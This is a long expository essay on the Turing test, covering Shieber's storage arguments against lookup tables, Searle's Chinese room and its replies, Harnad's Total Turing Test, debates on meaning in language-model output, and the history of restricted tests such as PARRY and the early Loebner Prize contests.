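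The general capacity can be defined exactly as responding sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. The interrogator picks k sequences at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that types at random is therefore very unlikely to pass by happening to make sense.

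The number of possible remarks doubles with each binary digit of information in them, so a table that covers a fixed share of the sequences n digits long needs a number of entries proportional to 2ⁿ. A table with S digits of storage can therefore do this only until n reaches about log₂ S. Shieber's condition for intelligence is therefore that a machine can reply sensibly to arbitrary sequences of remarks whose length is at least logarithmic in its storage capacity. A table cannot meet this condition for long, because it would need more entries than it can store.

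An interrogator can apply this without opening the machine, because no machine can store more than the universe can hold. Shieber estimated that limit at 10²⁰⁰ binary digits by assuming one digit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows and rounding up. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, and English text carries roughly one binary digit per character. The interrogator therefore needs about 670 characters, or 140 words, to rule out a table of stored answers, which takes less than a minute of speech. If Shieber's estimate were too small by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, she would need about 800 words, or four minutes.

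By the same calculation, larger computers help a table only a little. With Turing's 10⁹ digits of storage, a table would run out after about 30 digits of questioning, or six words. With the 6.5 × 10¹² digits that LLaMa occupies, 6,500 times as many, it would run out after about 43 digits, or between eight and nine words.

Shieber later dropped the assumption about the size of the universe. A reply can travel from where it is stored no faster than light, so a larger table is slower. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated that even at the most generous density of storage, a table could keep up a conversation for only about 27 seconds. A store a mile in radius, with 10¹² digits in each cubic centimetre, could do so for 5.6 seconds. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute. Turing's players type, and at 40 words a minute the same 27 seconds of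 talk would take a little over two minutes, still less than the five minutes in Turing's forecast.

The calculation depends on how the interrogator chooses her questions. Shieber assumes that she samples at random from everything she could say, but real people open with greetings and ask where the other person comes from. A table that covered only common conversations could last much longer against an unimaginative interrogator than its size suggests. Shieber also describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to a line she knows the program handles well. An outsider reading the transcript cannot tell that this has happened, so Shieber thinks that a Turing test, like many interactive proofs, convinces only the person who asks the questions.

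Ruling out tables does not show that a machine thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the laws of nature might allow other ways of merely simulating intelligence, and Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument.

His idea of treating the length of the questioning as a measurable resource has since reached AI research. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) names his paper as its closest formal precedent. In the 2026 paper's game, a program B talks to an unknown partner, which is either another copy of B or a different program A instructed to imitate B. A succeeds if B identifies its partner correctly with a probability of at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin over guessing. In one variant, A can question a copy of B for n rounds beforehand, and the margin depends on n. This variant is useful because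 B might hold a secret password, which A cannot guess, however capable it is, but can ask for.

### Whether a language model is a compressed table

A language model is too small to contain a complete table. In the worked example above, a table for a single exchange has 10¹⁵ entries, and at one binary digit per entry it would take about 150 times LLaMa's storage. Language models reproduce some passages of their training text almost word for word. But an interrogator can easily say something that nobody has said before, and a model with no stored reply then has to calculate one. It uses the same parameters for every conversation, so a longer conversation doesn't require more of them.

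A more careful critic might call the model a compressed table, one that clever programming has shrunk until it fits in memory. McDermott illustrates the shrinking with an interrogator who says early on, "My name is Pradeep", and warns that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs a separate branch for every possible name. A program that stores the name in a labelled slot and copies it out later needs only one branch for all names. Block thought that a table with enough devices like this might become small enough to exist and still be unintelligent. McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", because programming consists of such devices, and enough of them would turn the table into an ordinary program.

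Any program that can converse could be called a compressed table of answers, since someone with unlimited time could run it on every possible conversation and record its replies. The same would be true of a person if someone could question them for an hour, reset them, and repeat this for every possible conversation. The description therefore doesn't count against language models in particular.

The amount of compression could count in a model's favour. In the late 1990s David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding a requirement to the Turing test. As McDermott summarises it, a program must be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Block's machine is far too large to meet this requirement. LLaMa is about 6,500 times larger than Turing thought necessary but tiny compared with Block's table, and it could hardly hold a sensible conversation on an unforeseen subject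 without having extracted some regularities from its training text. By Shieber's measure, a table of LLaMa's size would also run out of answers hundreds of words before the end of five minutes of unpredictable questioning.

In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) argues that the success of language models shows that a machine can master human language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who, before then, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who came to think less of conversation as a sign of intelligence only after machines became good at it. It will not persuade a critic who always held, as Jefferson did, that good replies are not enough. But such a critic can no longer rely on Block's example, because a language model does not store its replies in advance and no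 team wrote them.

### Critical size

In his 1950 paper, Turing also speculated about what might happen when a machine becomes large enough. He was answering Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing restated her point by saying that a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

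Turing then compared minds to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a certain critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are like the small pile, and on average give back less than one idea for each idea they receive. A few are "supercritical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that his comparisons were not convincing arguments. A lookup table could not be supercritical, since it answers each remark with a single reply composed in advance.

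Gonçalves claims that machine learning has borne out the conjecture. Once a model passes certain thresholds of data and computation, he writes, it shows characteristic improvements in its ability to generalise, or handle cases that were not in its training data. He adds that these effects need more study and that people tend to over-interpret them.

The match with Turing's conjecture is loose. Turing was describing a chain reaction in which one idea sets off others, and a model could become much better at handling new cases without starting one. A threshold can also come from the way people mark the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the chance of getting each step right rises smoothly from 50 to 90 per cent as models grow. The chance of getting all ten right then rises from about one in a thousand to about one in three, so on a test that gives no marks for partial answers, the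 steady improvement looks sudden.

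## Text alone: the Chinese room and the demand for a body

Because the players only typed, the interrogator could not judge a machine by its looks, and engineers could work on conversation without first building eyes and hands. Turing thought the test lost very little this way, since the interrogator could still ask about almost anything. Near the end of his 1950 paper, he considered preparing a machine for the game by giving it the best sense organs that money could buy and then teaching it English, as people teach a child, but he did not propose changing the game itself.

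Two later critics thought that the restriction to text seriously weakened the test. The American philosopher John Searle argued that a program could type all the right answers without understanding any of them. His objection applies to every program, including one that works out each reply as it goes, whereas Block's applied only to a table of stored replies. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that people can do much more than converse, and that words have to connect with things in the world.

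### Searle's room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions because they held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view "strong AI", which he defined as the claim that a computer with the right program has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds.

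Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the computer's work himself. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and call the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

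The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Someone who reads only the answers would find the English and Chinese ones equally good. Yet he understands the English and, he says, not a word of the Chinese.

The Chinese room is a version of the paper machine in Turing's chess trial of 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the operator of a paper machine does not need to know that the symbols stand for chess moves. Turing was interested in what the opponent would believe, whereas Searle asked what the operator understood.

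The encyclopedia sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle gave a more general version of the argument in 1984. He argued that programs work only with syntax, the shapes and arrangement of symbols, while human minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about something. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics, he concluded, so a program alone is not enough for a mind. He used the Chinese room to support the claim that syntax is not enough.

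The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this version: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. His serious point is that a running program is a physical process and can have effects that a list of instructions cannot. Searle's reply, in effect, is that baking a cake depends on flour and heat, whereas under strong AI the ingredients are irrelevant. He insisted that anyone could run the same program on water pipes, and that the pipes would understand nothing.

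### The replies

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Searle argued that the man would then contain the entire system and still not know that the story was about a hamburger.

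This answer assumes that a part of a person cannot understand something unless the person does. Copeland denies this, and gives the example of modules in the brain that solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few fielders could solve them on paper.

The philosopher David Cole pointed out that in an unrestricted test, the questions in Chinese would include "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. Cole concluded that if anyone understands the questions, it is a person distinct from Searle, whose beliefs and memories come from the program. Searle's failure to understand Chinese would then be no evidence about whether that person does.

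Searle had considered a simpler version of this idea, in which one subsystem of the man understands English and another understands Chinese. He replied that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He added that the only reason to credit it with understanding was that it passed the Turing test, and that the dispute was partly about whether the test was adequate. He is right that his critics cannot simply assume the test is adequate, but Cole's objection does not depend on the test. It removes Searle's evidence that nobody in the room understands Chinese, though it does not show that somebody does.

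The robot reply, which came from Yale, holds that a computer shut in a room may not know what "hamburger" means, but a computer in a robot that can see, walk and pick things up would. Searle pointed out that this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, unaware that some of his Chinese symbols come from its camera and others move its arms and legs. For him, the camera only adds more symbols to sort. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between words and things, but that this does not show every kind would fail.

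None of the six replies Searle answered in 1980 was about speed, but later critics stressed its importance. Daniel Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice. The psychologist Steven Pinker used an example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which a person who waves a magnet in a dark room makes electromagnetic waves but sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light cannot consist of them. Pinker thinks Searle likewise slowed the computation until people no longer recognised it as understanding.

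With a modern language model, this slowing would be extreme. A man who worked through LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand, doing one multiplication a second without sleeping, would need nearly 13,000 years to produce each word or piece of a word. It is hard to trust anyone's sense of what he would understand by the end of a conversation.

This weakens Searle's appeal to what seems obvious, but it doesn't defend strong AI as he defined it. Under strong AI, the right program is sufficient for a mind, and a program has the same steps at any speed, so anyone who also requires speed has changed the claim. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett and holds that extreme slowness does not rule out thinking.

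Harnad rejected the comparison with light. He argued that the slow waves from the magnet are light, though people cannot see them, and that there is no reason to expect symbol handling to become thought above a certain speed. His remark about slow waves helps the Churchlands, because it allows that the room could contain something the person in it cannot detect. His doubt about a speed threshold is a better objection to Dennett.

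### What the argument attacks

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he held that people are machines and that they think. He allowed that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours might think too, and that other chemical processes might also produce thought. He considered this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. But he denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program.

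Searle also thought his example counted against the Turing test, since two systems could pass it when only one of them understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the test disputes this. If the laws of nature prevented any program from imitating a Chinese speaker, no program would pass, and the test could still be good at identifying whatever does think. The room would refute the test as a definition of thinking, as Block's table does, but it would not make passing poor evidence of thinking. To object to the test as evidence, Searle needs some reason to believe that programs can pass in the actual world.

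For about four decades this was a serious gap. As late as 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that understood Chinese well enough to pass was "so far beyond" existing technology as to be science fiction. Language models have now passed controlled versions of the test, which closes much of the gap. Anyone who still trusts the test as a measure of understanding now has to reject a step in Searle's argument, because his conclusion implies that these models passed without understanding.

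Searle agreed that if a robot behaved like a human over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it "pending some reason not to". He thought people would stop doing so once they learnt that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. This is his answer to the case that Moor's inductive reading left open, in which the technician opens the machine and finds a program but no cable.

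The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt made a similar distinction in 2002. They granted that the Chinese room refutes the claim that any program that passes the test must understand, but denied that it refutes the claim that someone could write a program that understands by ordinary criteria.

The most familiar defence of the test, which Turing used against Jefferson, is that people judge one another by behaviour too. Searle replied that he was asking what people attribute to others when they say that others have minds, not how they know it. But if conversation is normally enough to show that a stranger understands English, he still has to explain what further evidence a machine would need to supply. The encyclopedia's entry on the room raises the awkward case of visitors from another planet, who might be offended if people withheld judgement about whether they understood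 until after a brain scan.

### Harnad's Total Turing Test

Harnad thought that Searle had refuted the text version of the test, which Harnad called the "pen-pal" version, and that a harder test was needed. He defended Searle's argument in a 1989 paper and set out the new test in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991). To pass this Total Turing Test, a candidate must do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, so well that people cannot tell the difference. It has to recognise and handle things as well as talk about them. Harnad did not think it needed to look human, since film audiences had already taken to the robots of Star Wars.

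His reason for asking for everything at once comes from science. Anyone could invent countless false laws of motion that fit a few objects in a few situations, but most would fail if they had to cover more. Similarly, there are many ways to build a program that only plays chess or answers questions about restaurants, but far fewer ways to build a candidate that does everything people do.

Harnad also wanted to explain how words get their meaning, which he called the symbol grounding problem. A person who tries to learn a language only from a dictionary in that language will find unknown words defined by other unknown words. Some words must therefore get their meaning from something other than words. Harnad proposed that the most basic symbols should name categories that a system can pick out with its senses, such as things it has learnt to recognise by sight. Other symbols could then build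 on these.

Stevan Harnad argued that Searle's method fails against a robot that passes the Total Turing Test, which covers physical abilities as well as conversation. To show that such a robot does not see, Searle must do everything that the robot does inside and still not see. If he receives only the output of its light sensors, he has left out part of the robot, and the systems reply is correct. If he takes the place of the sensors and looks at the objects himself, he sees them. Searle's answer to the robot reply leaves out the sensors, because he starts work only after the camera has turned the scene into symbols.

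Harnad accepted that his argument removes an objection to the robot without proving that the robot has a mind. He went further than most critics of the test, and held that no behaviour could show that anyone but oneself has a mind. He rejected Moor's comparison of belief in other minds to belief in the unseen things of science. Physicists need quarks to explain what they observe, he argued, but an explanation of how a robot talks and moves would work equally well whether or not the robot felt anything. His reason for trusting the robot was that people have no better evidence of each other's minds.

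In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad arranged the possible tests in a hierarchy. The lowest level covers fragments of human ability, followed by typed conversation (T2), full robotic ability (T3), the detailed internal workings of the body (T4) and total indistinguishability. He had already guessed in 1991 that matching a person's neurons and molecules would be unnecessary, since a robot that passed T3 would have solved all the real problems.

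### Whether conversation already needs a body

Harnad doubted that anything could pass the text test without the abilities that the Total Turing Test demands. He found it hard to imagine a machine that chatted coherently about objects "till doomsday" on hearsay alone. He also noted that many animals perceive and act without language, but he knew of none that had language without those abilities. As the philosopher Larry Hauser objected in 1993, this undermines Harnad's case for a new test, because if only something with robotic abilities can hold a good conversation, the text test already tests for those abilities.

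Robert French took the idea to an extreme in *Peeking behind the screen*, arguing that only something with a nearly human body that had lived a human life could pass a rigorous text test. He thought this made the test useless, like testing people's strength by asking them to lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but no one could, so the test would never identify a strong person.

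These arguments implied that a program without a body would fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Turing test still reflects that expectation. It describes GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as "not close" to passing because it neither perceives nor acts and its understanding is in doubt. Later models have passed controlled tests in text, so the remark is now out of date. The lack of perception and action was also a poor reason to expect failure, because Turing designed the test to exclude bodies, and a witness who only types does not have to see or move anything.

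When the encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room put Searle's argument to OpenAI's ChatGPT, the chatbot first said that it understood English, then agreed that the argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The entry concluded that a system that argues it understands nothing will not pass the Turing test. But this is the behavior of one chatbot, and instructions to play a human character can suppress it, so it is not evidence that a program needs a body to converse.

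Harnad could fairly reply that nobody has yet tested a model in a conversation of unlimited length, and French that the tests were not rigorous enough. Even so, far more conversation is possible without a body than either of them expected. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz concludes that language can generate coherent continuations of itself without any grounding in the outside world, and suggests that human language works this way too.

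The success of language models supports the first half of this better than the second. A model can learn that people drop hot pans because many people have written about doing so. It has never held a pan, but the writers had, and their experience shaped the text it learnt from. A large collection of ordinary writing contains far more of this kind of evidence than a dictionary does. So a model may not need a body of its own, because it can draw on what people with bodies have written. That counts as grounding only if secondhand reports are enough, and Harnad denied that they are.

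### Whether a model's words mean anything

A sentence can have a meaning that its producer does not understand. Passengers can rely on a departure board that shows the train to Leeds is late, although the board understands nothing. Searle accepted that a machine's output can have this kind of meaning, but held that the meaning comes from the people who program and use the machine. Recent writers disagree about whether the output of language models has even that, and about what a model would need in order to understand what it types.

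Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the replies of systems such as ChatGPT have no literal meaning. They hold that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Their argument does not depend on how well a model converses. If it is right, an interrogator who finds a reply witty or informative is reading a meaning into it that it lacks.

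Names are a useful test of this view. When ChatGPT types "Aristotle", the word seems to refer to the philosopher. On a well-known account by the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to someone because speakers have passed it on since it was first given. Steffen Koch argues that a model's names refer because such chains connect them to the people who wrote its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this explanation but holds that the model's sentences can be true or false because of its designers' intentions. This second account fits the departure board well, since its makers intended it to report on trains, but a language model is a harder case because its makers did not foresee most of what it would say.

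Neither account shows that a model understands its own words, which was Searle's question. He later linked understanding closely to consciousness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that he conflated the two. It distinguishes the structure of meaning from the experience of grasping a meaning, and argues that a system could genuinely understand without experiencing anything. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness is not enough for meaning. Someone who copies hieroglyphs is conscious, but that does not give the signs a meaning for him, so a conscious language model might not mean anything by its words either.

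The man in Searle's room is a conscious copyist, so Krzanowski's point fits the original example well. His consciousness also makes it harder to explain the failure to understand by a lack of consciousness. If understanding is a matter of structure, an interrogator can look for it with typed questions, by asking the witness to explain a word, draw a consequence from a story or notice a contradiction. If understanding also requires experience, she would be just as uncertain after watching a robot pick up the hamburger and eat it.

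## Which topics the interrogator may raise

Typing limits how a witness can answer but hardly limits what the interrogator can ask about. Turing's one restriction, that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", rules out requests for bodily feats but not for sums or sonnets, which a witness can produce by typing. Early programs could not handle such open questioning, so people who wanted to run the game with real programs fixed the subject or the manner of the conversation in advance. Critics objected that this removed most of what the game tests.

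### From chess to conversation

In his 1948 report, Turing expected a machine that learnt languages to impress people more than one that played games, because he considered language the more human skill. But learning a language seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement, so he settled on chess.

Gonçalves argues that the Manchester seminars of 1949 made Turing reconsider chess as a test of machine intelligence. Michael Polanyi held that a machine can play routine chess because people can specify the rules, and that it can practise any other art to the extent that people can specify its rules. Nobody can specify the rules of good conversation, so a machine that conversed well would be harder to dismiss than one that played chess.

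In his 2025 defence of the test, Gonçalves writes that Jefferson, like Polanyi, dismissed chess as rule-bound. His earlier history documents this only for Polanyi, largely from a book Polanyi published in 1958. In that history, Jefferson emphasizes speech. Jefferson's lecture repeated Descartes's point that a parrot says only what people have taught it, and located the "sudden and mysterious leap" from animals to man in the speech areas of the brain. Turing marked the Descartes passage in his copy of the lecture.

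Gonçalves calls the choice of conversation a concession to these critics. That probably explains the timing of Turing's choice better than the origin of the idea, since he had ranked language above chess a year before the seminars. He also didn't give up chess. One of the sample questions in his 1950 paper is a chess problem, and he returns to the game at the end.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

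In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested a program called PARRY, which played a paranoid patient. In a sample interview, it gives its name as Pat Smith and its age as 28, and steers the conversation to a bookmaker who didn't pay up. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reports that PARRY also tracks its own state of mind, so its replies become angrier when an interviewer provokes it.

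Colby's team gave psychiatrists transcripts of typed interviews with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the program. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, calls this perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on the Turing test, and reports that the psychiatrists did no better than chance. Colby counted 41 replies, 21 of them correct. With so few replies, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent.

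The interviewers chose their own topics, but PARRY's role as a paranoid patient still restricted the conversation. Paranoid patients often ignore a question or change the subject, so a psychiatrist could read PARRY's failures as symptoms. The psychiatrists who judged the transcripts also could not ask questions of their own. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the earlier conversation program ELIZA, responded with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that answers exactly as the patient does, "that is, not at all", and runs on a typewriter with no computer attached. The joke is crude about autism, but it makes a fair objection to the experiment, which is that an imitation proves less when the person being imitated is expected to make less sense.

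### The first Loebner Prize contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and a smaller prize each year for the most human-like entry. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett headed the prize committee, which included Weizenbaum.

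The committee saw that no program had any chance in an unrestricted game, so it added two rules. Each witness, human or machine, had one announced subject, and the judges had to keep to it. They also had to respond naturally, as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

According to Shieber, who was a referee, the committee recruited ten judges with no special knowledge of computers through a newspaper advertisement. It planned for six programs and four human witnesses, with about fifteen minutes for each conversation. The rented computers failed, which left only two human witnesses, and press deadlines cut the conversations to about seven minutes. Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people. The judges knew that there were at least two of each.

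Both humans had better average rankings than all six programs. The best program was Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose subject was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a human. Two judges took Colby's new entry, which talked about dissatisfactions in relationships, for a human, and one was fooled by a program that posed as a seven-year-old. In total, the judges mistook a program for a human in eight of sixty judgements.

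By Shieber's count, three judges nevertheless mistook Cynthia Clay, the human who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine, and one of them thought no human would know so much about the subject. Epstein counted only two judges who mistook a human for a program. He and Shieber also disagreed about how much the loss of two humans had distorted the results. Judges had been told to expect at least two humans, and only two were left, so a judge who followed the instructions and rated one of them a machine had to rate some program human. Epstein answered that this could explain at most two of the errors.

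PC Therapist did better than Turing's forecast, which required a program to mislead only three interrogators in ten after five minutes. But nobody who knew about conversation programs was impressed. It picked out keywords and repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns changed, often wrongly. When a judge complained that it was trying to make things difficult, "aren't you?", it repeated the whole complaint with "aren't i?" at the end. Hutchens gives the program's size as about five megabytes, a twenty-fifth of the storage Turing expected a successful player to have. It owed its result more to the choice of subject than to computing power.

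Weintraub won again in 1992, with the subject "men vs. women". Education Week (1994) reported that referees walked around the room at the third contest, in December 1993, to monitor the conversations. Weintraub won for the third time, with "liberal or conservative", and judges mistook two of the five humans, who were discussing abortion and martial arts, for programs (Education Week, *Answers*, 1994).

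### Shieber's case against the limits

Shieber's main argument is that the two rules removed the reason for using conversation at all. In Shieber's reconstruction, Turing reasoned that people show their intelligence by how they converse, so anything that interrogators mistake for a person in free conversation must be intelligent too. That inference depends on the interrogator being free to raise any topic. Without that freedom, a program can win the contest without giving anyone a reason to call it intelligent.

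He also doubted that the rules had a clear meaning. The referees tried to define a natural question as one you might ask a stranger in the next seat on a plane. If the subject were Washington, DC, you might ask whether the city has much crime, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbox. Asking about marmosets in Washington would be odd, but asking about marmosets in the Washington zoo would not, and it is hard to say whether that last question is about Washington or about marmosets. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people had called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The question alarmed the referees because it might have counted as politics. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

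Clay's answer shows why a conversation can't be confined to one subject. Understanding the nickname takes some knowledge of Hamlet, New York and how journalists describe politicians. An honest conversation about Shakespeare may need any of this, so the rule did not make a full imitation much easier. Shieber explains why by distinguishing a domain from a task. Finance is a domain, and taking money out of a bank account is a task, which a computer can do. If Charles Babbage had designed his calculating machine to multiply only even numbers, he would have limited its domain without making it any easier to build. The committee restricted only the domain, and the task was still open conversation.

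The ban on trickery helped the programs because it protected them where they were weakest. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked PC Therapist. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested repeating the same question several times, which they also forbade. Weintraub's choice of subject, whimsical conversation, helped him too, because a program that talks nonsense in a whimsical style is doing what its programmer promised. Shieber compared this with PARRY's paranoia and thought that Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

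Shieber thought that any test of behaviour easy enough for the programs of the time would reward tricks, and that a fair test would be out of reach for many years, so he did not want a better set of rules. He imagined a prize for human flight set up in 1492 and awarded every year. The first winner has springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress. Meanwhile other people have been studying birds and the movement of air, but their work has not made the jumps any higher. Epstein had made a similar remark after the 1991 contest, saying that there had been little progress in the twenty-five years since ELIZA.

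### Loebner's reply

Loebner answered Shieber in 1994 in *Why a Loebner Prize*. He wrote that his main aim was to develop the test itself, which scientists and philosophers had discussed for decades without trying it. He also wanted to encourage work on AI, and he insisted on a yearly prize so that entrants could rely on it and make long-term plans. He argued that a serious effort to fly with springs might at least have improved coaches, noting that Mozart had complained in 1781 of the pain a coach journey caused his backside.

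This is a fair point about research in general, since work on one problem often helps with another, but it does not answer the charge that the contest rewarded the wrong thing. The contest's results supported Shieber on this. Weintraub had won four of the first seven contests, according to Salon (1997).

*My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, an essay by the programmer of the chatbot Chip Vivant, quotes Loebner's answer to the claim that open conversation was too hard. He suggested that the judges choose the best of the "obviously artificial" entries instead of deciding which witnesses were human. An unrestricted contest would then be no problem, because nobody would expect a program to pass. Such a ranking can be useful long before any program comes close to passing, though it shows only which program the judges liked best.

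Loebner came to agree with Shieber about the subject rule itself. Loebner (2003) called it a "horrible rule". In a 2006 letter printed in *A Note to Our Readers* in The New Atlantis, he described it as the greatest objection to the 1991 contest and "not at all what Turing described".

### Dennett's quick probe

Dennett had argued against such limits in his chapter *Can Machines Think?* (1985), six years before he chaired the committee that imposed them. He warned against "tacit restrictions on the lines of questioning of the judges", which he thought led people to overestimate existing programs. Shieber quotes the warning in a footnote.

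Dennett's argument starts from what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win the imitation game unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. If this is true, the interrogator can sample a very wide range of abilities with a few minutes of well-chosen questions and doesn't have to check the rest. Dennett pointed out that the assumption is false for chess, because by 1985 there were programs that played it well and could do nothing else. This is a better reason than Polanyi's for preferring conversation, because it depends only on whether a machine can have the skill without other abilities, not on whether people can write down the rules.

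One of his examples is a joke in which a genie in a bottle offers an Irishman two wishes. The Irishman wishes for a pint of Guinness, and the glass refills itself as he drinks. When the genie asks for his second wish, he says he'll have another of these. The interrogator then asks the witness to explain the story and say whether there is anything funny or sad about it.

A child could give some sort of answer, but the question takes a great deal of knowledge. The witness has to see that a second glass is worthless to someone whose first never runs out, that magic wishes are rare and people in stories tend to waste them, and that the man has not noticed or is enjoying his drink too much to care. To say why the story might be sad, it needs to know something about drinking and about jokes that make fun of the Irish. The story states none of this. A programmer could store an explanation of this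 joke, but not of every joke an interrogator might tell.

Dennett also described trying an unexpected question on a real program, CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner had written at Yale to answer questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the former US Secretary of State. When someone asked whether Vance's wife had ever met Mrs Begin, the wife of Israel's prime minister, the program answered that they had met at a state dinner in Israel in January 1980. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no. It had the relevant facts about his meetings but could not connect them with the question, a limitation that its good answers did not reveal.

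In *Turing Tests*, a short notice on an AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) recommends another of Dennett's comparisons, a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and have a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these almost certainly offers much more. But a small town that wanted the title could hire some musicians, a team and a cook, rent a cheap Rembrandt, and pass while offering little else.

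A restricted Turing test invites this kind of cheating because the entrants know in advance what the judges will ask for. Entrants in an unrestricted test don't know this, so they can prepare reliably only by building a program with broad abilities. Firschein reports Dennett's conclusion that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions were everywhere.

Dennett's part in the 1991 contest is less inconsistent than it looks. He told Shieber that the prize would teach people little about AI for a long time, though it might teach them something about social psychology. Shieber replied that it could not teach social psychology well either, because nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment.

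Dennett's quick-probe assumption is a factual claim, and a machine that could converse well but do nothing else would refute it. Language models are the most serious candidate so far. They can explain jokes like the Irishman's, so asking for an explanation no longer separates programs from people. But unlike the chess programs of 1985, they can also do many other things, which is roughly what the assumption predicts.

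### The contest without a set subject

The Loebner contest dropped its subject rule in 1995. Hutchens, who entered programs the following year, writes that the judges could now talk about anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish, and that the programs did considerably worse. The 1995 judges also all worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. Because the organisers changed the subjects, the permitted tricks and the judges at once, the contest could not show which change hurt the programs' performance most.

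The transcripts show how the programs failed. When one judge asked PC Therapist "Who is Muddy Waters?", meaning the blues singer, the program replied with a saying about people who drink only water and walk everywhere. The four-word question was enough to show that the program had matched a word without knowing the name.

Thomas Whalen's program had won the last restricted contest, in 1994, and for 1995 he tried to limit the topics through the character it played. The character was a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner was about to lose his job because his boss thought he had stolen a radio. The program answered well when the judge asked where he worked and why the boss was angry. But it also insulted the judge, and when the judge objected, it could only reply "Huh?" and "Beats me."

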